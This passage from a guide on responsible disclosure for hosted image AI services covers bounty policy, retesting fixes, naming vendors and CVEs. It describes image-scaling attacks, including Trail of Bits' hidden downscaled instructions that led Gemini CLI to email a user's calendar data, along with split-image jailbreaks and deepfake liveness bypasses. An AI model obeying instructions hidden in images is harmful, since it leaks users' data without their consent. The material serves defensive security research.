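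| Google open source | Product-flaw reports stopped in October | Press report by Help Net Security | Possible for flaws in Google's open-source image libraries |

The details of the last three changes come from press reports, so finders should check the companies' current rules before relying on them. None of the changes seems to have been aimed at image services, and by early November no one had reported a comparable freeze of Google's AI programme or OpenAI's programmes. Microsoft has added a rule that affects all its products, including those that handle images. The company may suspend people who send many reports that no human has validated, and it requires researchers to take responsibility for anything an AI tool wrote for them.

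People who run or study bounties disagree about the remedy. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Computer Weekly that companies should pay less now that AI has made bugs cheaper to find. Moussouris doubts that narrowing the scope of bounties would help, because attackers ignore scope, and says that even modest payments attract "low-cost AI labour". HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins replied that curl is unusual, since open-source projects have small teams and most HackerOne customers get help with triage.

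OpenAI did the opposite in November, raising its awards and adding a bonus for high-quality reports. Pogorelec reports that a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate a bug and see when someone can exploit it. Clubic notes that OpenAI did not present the increase as a response to weak AI-written reports, but the bonus does reward quality that a careless reporter cannot easily fake.

Reports about image classifiers may be easier to check than the reports that overwhelmed curl, because a triager can resubmit the altered picture and its control within seconds. A busy team is more likely to give up too early when checking a jailbreak that works only occasionally.

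## Checking the fix and deciding what to publish

When a provider announces that it has fixed a flaw in a hosted image service, the finder has to test the service again before telling readers that the flaw is gone. They can't compare the old and new versions of the software, as they could if it were installed on their own computer, so they have to rely on the images the service returns.

### What a fix can be

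The provider can change how the service prepares a picture before the model receives it, for instance by refusing very large uploads or shrinking them differently. This can be quick because the model does not need retraining. But attackers who work out the new processing may be able to design pictures that exploit it.

*Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (Rashid and Dasu, 2026) shows how attackers can respond to an input filter, which checks each picture and rejects suspicious ones. The paper's simplest jailbreak cuts a forbidden picture into pieces that each look harmless. A provider can defeat it with a filter that joins the pieces before checking them, so the researchers designed later versions that this filter does not affect.

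Retraining changes the model itself. Rashid and Dasu propose a way to include split pictures in safety training that reuses existing human ratings, because collecting new ones at scale would be too expensive. Retraining can protect against a whole method of attack, but it may introduce errors elsewhere.

Sometimes the best repair is to remove a feature. In the LiveBugger study of liveness checks, Li and colleagues recommended abandoning checks that rely on a single still photograph. After such a removal, a finder can check that the service refuses requests for the feature, including those from older versions of an app.

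A warning leaves the flaw in place and relies on users to be careful. Gemini CLI lets people type commands to Google's Gemini model on their own computers. After a 2025 flaw in it, Google told SC Media that users who run the program without a sandbox (an isolated area that limits damage) see a permanent red warning. The same attack may still work after such a change, so a useful retest checks whether users notice the warning in time.

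A provider may also decide to change nothing. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes invisible text in emails that Gemini reads when it summarises them. Google called this social engineering, an attack that works by deceiving the user, and declined to fix it.

### Why blocking the submitted files proves little

The easiest way for a provider to stop a reported picture is to store the file's checksum and reject any upload that matches. But changing a single pixel gives the file a different checksum, and an attacker would normally make new pictures anyway. Software that detects near copies is harder to evade, but it won't detect a different picture made by the same method.

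A finder who resubmits only the original files cannot tell a blocklist from a real repair. A useful retest has four parts:

- **The original files.** If they still work, the provider may not have introduced the fix in the finder's region or for their type of account.
- **Fresh variants.** These are new pictures, made by the same method, that the provider has never received. The finder can prepare them before sending the report and keep them back.
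- **Control images.** The service should still handle the unaltered pictures correctly, and should not reject harmless ones. Without controls, a service that blocks everything would seem to be fixed.
- **A repeat several weeks later.** The provider may have introduced the change gradually, or replaced the model with one that has the old flaw.

The LiveBugger team's tests of one vendor's demonstration app show why fresh variants should include attempts to get around the new defence. The app checked whether a video was continuous, and it detected, with high confidence, fakes based on separate clips joined together. The researchers then recorded a continuous video and based a new fake on it. The app's confidence score for an attack fell from 0.99 to about 0.5, its threshold for raising an alarm. The new fake did not fully beat the defence, but testing only the first kind would have made the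 defence look much stronger than it was.

For a moderation service, the results might have the following explanations:

| Original attack files | Fresh variants | Harmless controls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still work | Still work | Accepted | No fix, or it has not reached this account |
| Blocked | Still work | Accepted | The provider blocked particular files |
| Blocked | Blocked | Many rejected | The filter is too strict |
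| Blocked | Blocked | Accepted | The fix works against the variants tested |

Even if none of 100 fresh variants works, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate reaches 3.7%. That may be good enough for a moderation service, which misses some pictures anyway, but it may not be for a liveness check. At a success rate of 3.7%, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have a 53% chance of getting in, so the provider should also limit the number of attempts.

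A retest is a new test of a live service, so the finder should confirm that the provider's permission still covers it. A result reported as "None of 100 new variants worked on 24 June" is more informative than "the provider has fixed the flaw", and it stays true if the provider replaces the model in July.

### Image scaling in 2019

The image-scaling attack shows that a flaw can reappear years after researchers report it. The attack exploits the way a service discards pixels when it shrinks a picture. If the service shrinks a picture from 800 by 600 pixels to 224 by 224 by picking one original pixel for each new one, about 90% of the original pixels never reach the model. An attacker can therefore hide a second picture in the pixels that remain.

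The model may work perfectly in such an attack. If the small picture shows a wolf, "wolf" is the right answer, even though a person looking at the upload sees sheep, so retraining the model to recognise animals better would not help.

In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), Xiao, Chen and colleagues tested this attack on labelling services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba's cloud business, Aliyun. The providers did not reveal how they shrank pictures, but this secrecy gave little protection. Most developers use the same open-source libraries, so there were few likely methods, and the researchers needed about 150 test pictures and at most several minutes to find a service's settings.

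They then collected 935 pictures in 17 categories, none of which included sheep or similar animals, and altered each one so that it would become a picture of a sheep when scaled down. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent returned "sheep" or "goat" as the label with the highest confidence for all 935. Azure's answers were harder to score because it returned both tags and descriptions. It tagged more than 60% of the pictures "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

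The researchers reported the flaw to all four companies. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and were working on a fix. Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing possible solutions with the researchers. The footnote that reports these responses gives no dates and describes unfinished work, so it does not establish that any of the four later repaired its service.

Xiao and colleagues also discussed possible repairs. A service could reject every picture that isn't already the right size, but this is impractical when the public uploads pictures of all sizes. It could remove random rows or columns of pixels before shrinking, which makes the result harder for an attacker to predict but may reduce picture quality. Or it could compare the colours before and after shrinking and reject pictures that change too much.

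Some services also crop, blur or rotate pictures before shrinking them, which can ruin an attack by accident. But the researchers warned that attackers who know the exact operation can often allow for it in advance.

### The same weakness in 2025

In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits used the same kind of flaw for prompt injection. The firm's *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes pictures that look harmless at full size but reveal written instructions when a service shrinks them. The attack worked on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface, Gemini CLI, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Vertex AI Studio, a tool for developers. It also worked on Genspark, another company's AI assistant.

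The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI with Zapier, a service that lets the model act in other programs. A user uploaded a picture, and the hidden text made the model email the user's calendar data to an attacker. Under Zapier's default settings for this connection, Gemini CLI approved such actions automatically, so the user had no chance to refuse. Gemini CLI also showed no preview of the smaller picture. Vertex AI Studio showed only the full-size version, which concealed the instructions.

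According to the podcast Daily Security Review, Google's defence was that the attack requires non-default settings, such as automatic approval of actions, but Trail of Bits called its configuration the default. Both could be accurate, since Trail of Bits was referring to the default for the Zapier connection, which may override Gemini CLI's normal behaviour. Google's defence applies to the theft of calendar data, which depended on an unsafe permission. It does not explain why users of Vertex AI Studio saw a different picture from the one the model received.

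Two months earlier, Google had warned in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) that emails, documents and calendar invitations could contain hidden instructions. The disagreement therefore seems to have been about who was responsible for the unsafe permission.

Trail of Bits' main recommendation was to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action. It also advised services to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures, or at least to show users exactly what the model receives. It did not think looking for a safer shrinking method was a reliable defense. The shrinking method matters for retesting because attackers have to design each picture for a particular one. If the provider switched methods, the old attack files would probably stop working, but new ones might still succeed.

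The disclosure is poorly documented. Trail of Bits' post does not include the date the firm contacted Google, whether the two agreed on an embargo, or any reply from Google. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* does not include a reply from Google either. Trail of Bits' list of its disclosures dates the work only to 2025. By contrast, the 2025 Gemini CLI flaw that SC Media covered has a clear timeline. The security company Tracebit reported it on 27 June, and Google released a fix on 25 July.

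There seems to be no public statement that Google changed how its products shrink pictures in response to Trail of Bits. In April 2026, Google began requiring Gemini CLI users to mark a folder as trusted before the program could read configuration files in it, according to The Hacker News (2026). But that update dealt with malicious configuration files, and nothing connects it to the image attack.

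Trail of Bits did not report retesting the services of the four providers from 2019, so we can't conclude that they ignored the warning. Google was not one of the four, and the harm had changed from a wrong label to stolen data. The case shows that reporting a flaw to the affected providers does not remove it from the rest of the industry. Google had particular reason to know about this flaw, since the 2019 paper also found that the default shrinking methods in TensorFlow, Google's own machine-learning framework, were vulnerable.

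Trail of Bits offers one reason the weakness received so little attention. Pictures were originally shrunk because models required a fixed size. Newer models require this less often, but the systems around them may still shrink pictures, and a security team that reviewed only the model could easily miss this. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a Black Hat Europe talk about the same research, extended the warning to other processing steps, including changes to audio.

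### Naming the provider

A finder who publishes has to decide whether to name the affected services. Xiao and colleagues named all four, although none had announced a complete repair. The LiveBugger team replaced vendor and app names with code names to reduce the risk to them.

Naming the provider helps customers most, because a bank that reads about a flaw in "Vendor C" has no reason to act. It also lets other researchers repeat the test and check whether the provider has kept its promises. Code names remove much of the public pressure to fix the flaw, though the LiveBugger team reported that one vendor joined a deepfake detection project after receiving the team's findings.

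The case for hiding the provider's name is strongest when the flaw is easy to exploit, the provider has not fixed it and customers cannot protect themselves. Even then, a code name works only if the rest of the paper does not reveal who the provider is. The LiveBugger paper describes one vendor as a leader in China's market for AI cloud services, and one app as belonging to a five-star Chinese airline with 30 million users or downloads. Readers who know the market could probably identify both. A researcher who wants to keep companies anonymous should remove such clues and give ranges instead of exact user numbers.

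Code names can also be temporary. The researchers could promise to reveal the real names on a set date, or once a retest shows that the flaw is gone. Meanwhile, they could warn known customers privately, as far as any agreement with the provider allows.

### Releasing code and pictures

Published code lets providers and customers test their own systems and other researchers check the results. It also saves attackers work, though less if the paper explains the attack well enough to rebuild it without the code. Xiao and colleagues published the code for their 2019 attack, but a group of students at University College London rebuilt the attack from the paper without using that code. According to Bentham's Gaze's *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (2021), they were able to do this as coursework because the paper explained the mathematics well.

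Withholding the code would therefore not have stopped a capable attacker, though it might have stopped people who can run a program but cannot write one from a mathematical description. The openness also had a benefit, because while rebuilding the attack, the students found a fairly simple way to disable the altered pictures and recover the original content.

Trail of Bits also released Anamorpher, an open-source tool with a visual interface for making such pictures. Because it works with several shrinking methods, a company can use it to check whether a new method is safer. But the visual interface also makes the tool easier for attackers to use, and the firm released it without announcing that Google had made any repair. Publishing only a program that detects altered pictures would have given defenders less to test with, but it would have been safer until the affected companies had responded.

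| Work | Providers named? | Attack code |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | Released |
| LiveBugger, 2022 | No, code names | Release planned |
| Trail of Bits, 2025 | Yes | Released as a tool |

A finder can also publish the success rate without any working pictures. Customers can judge how serious the flaw is from a sentence such as "the method worked on 31 of 40 pictures on 3 May", which gives attackers little help. Readers have to trust the figure, but the finder can reduce this problem by giving the files to reviewers in confidence, or to another research group that agrees to repeat the test.

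If readers need to see an example, a harmless one is usually enough. Xiao and colleagues used sheep and wolves, which illustrate the attack as well as a banned picture would. Researchers can also print a reduced or recompressed copy that no longer works, but they should test it first because some altered pictures still work after compression. They should also check the paper's accompanying files, since a website may offer the original picture for download beside the harmless version.

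Withholding only the code, as the split-image researchers reportedly planned to do, does very little to protect a provider if the paper fully explains the method. The authors could then leave out the decisive step until the provider has had time to respond, and state clearly that they have done so.

### What the security conferences require

The major security conferences now expect authors to explain such decisions when they submit a paper. Since its 2025 conference, USENIX Security has required every submission to discuss ethics. It also expects authors to share their code and data or explain why they cannot. ACM CCS has a similar policy.

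In the 2025 call for papers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the organisers considered it ethical to notify vendors 45 to 90 days before publication, and wanted longer delays only in exceptional cases. Authors did not have to notify the vendor before submitting a paper, but they had to describe the disclosure steps they had taken or planned.

The 2017 paper that tested Google's Cloud Vision does not mention contacting Google, but a similar paper would probably need a statement about this today. Reviewers cannot easily confirm that a provider received a report or that a retest took place, so they still depend heavily on what authors tell them. Authors can help by attaching the provider's acknowledgement, with names removed if necessary.

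The conferences do not require the provider to have fixed the flaw. Such a rule would let any company prevent publication by doing nothing. Their policies change from year to year, so authors should read the current call for papers before they agree to an embargo.

### CVE identifiers for hosted services

A CVE identifier gives everyone the same name for a flaw. It was mainly meant to help customers check whether they had installed the right patch, so flaws in hosted services usually did not get one.

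In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would start issuing CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to do anything. Google Cloud made a similar commitment that November and said it would tag such records "exclusively-hosted-service", meaning that customers have nothing to patch.

These policies can cover AI products. In June 2025, Microsoft issued CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant leak a company's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. The same attack delivered through an image should also qualify.

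Most flaws in image models would not reach this threshold. On a literal reading of Microsoft's severity table, a mislabelled photograph or a moderation bypass is only a content-related issue, so neither is likely to get an identifier under the 2024 policy. A flaw that lets an altered photograph trick a shopping agent into paying without asking might get one.

The Trail of Bits attack shows that the result can depend on the product. Vertex AI belongs to Google Cloud, so a critical flaw there would fall under the 2024 policy. The policy does not clearly apply to Gemini's consumer website, which is a separate product. Gemini CLI is a program that people install, so a flaw in its code could get an ordinary CVE identifier with a list of affected versions.

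Without an identifier, customers may not realise that two articles describe the same flaw, and researchers may report it again. The flaw is also missing from the databases that companies use to judge how often a supplier has had problems. Customers who need to know whether an attacker could have reached their data last year may have no official record to check.

Other records can fill part of the gap. The security company Tenable published its own advisory, *Gemini Browsing Tool*, on a flaw that let the tool leak a user's saved information and location. It gives the date of the report, 16 April 2025, and confirms that Google now blocks this kind of leak. 0DIN's *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), a record in a third party's register, credits the finder and gives the dates of disclosure, 4 February 2025, and publication, 156 days later. But customers have to know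 that these collections exist, and each has its own numbering and severity ratings.

There are also reasons not to give every flaw in a hosted service an identifier. A security team that receives hundreds of records requiring no action may overlook one that does. Google's tag helps with this problem because customers can use it to filter those records out. It may also be unclear which versions of a model a flaw affects.

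A finder can use the original report to ask for an identifier and explain which security boundary the flaw crosses. If the provider refuses, the finder should publish the provider's case number, the exact name of the service and the first and last dates on which the attack worked. Those dates are the closest substitute for the version numbers in an ordinary record.

### A model disclosure statement

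A paper about a flaw in a hosted image service should include a short statement covering the following:

1. the service tested, and the dates of the tests;
2. who received the report, when, and under what case number;
3. the embargo that the authors proposed, and any change to it;
4. the provider's replies, including silence or a refusal;
5. the fix as the provider described it, and the results of the authors' own retests;
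6. the last date on which any version of the attack worked;
7. what the authors withheld, why, and who can get access to it;
8. how the authors protected other people during the tests;
9. the CVE identifier, or another public reference if there is none;
10. any bounty, and any agreement that limited what the authors could publish.

The fifth and sixth points need the most care, because readers will use them to decide whether the service is safe now. The following statement is for an invented moderation service, in the final version of a paper whose authors reported the flaw on 1 March 2026:

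> We tested Provider A's moderation service between 2 and 20 February 2026, using our own accounts and lawful pictures, and accessed no other customer's data. On 1 March we reported the flaw to the provider's security team (case 48213) and said we would publish after 90 days. The team confirmed the flaw on 12 March but gave no date for a fix. On 1 June we posted a preprint without attack code or working pictures. On 20 June the provider told us that it had changed how the service shrinks pictures. When we retested on 24 June, none of the 40 original files worked, but 2 of 100 new variants did. The service still blocked all 100 unaltered banned pictures and accepted all 100 harmless ones. On 5 August, 3 of 100 further variants worked, so we consider the flaw reduced but not eliminated. We use a code name for the provider because the attack still sometimes works, and we will name it on 1 December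 2026. Reviewers received the code and pictures in confidence, and other researchers may ask us for access. The provider did not issue a CVE identifier. We accepted no bounty and signed no agreement that restricted publication.
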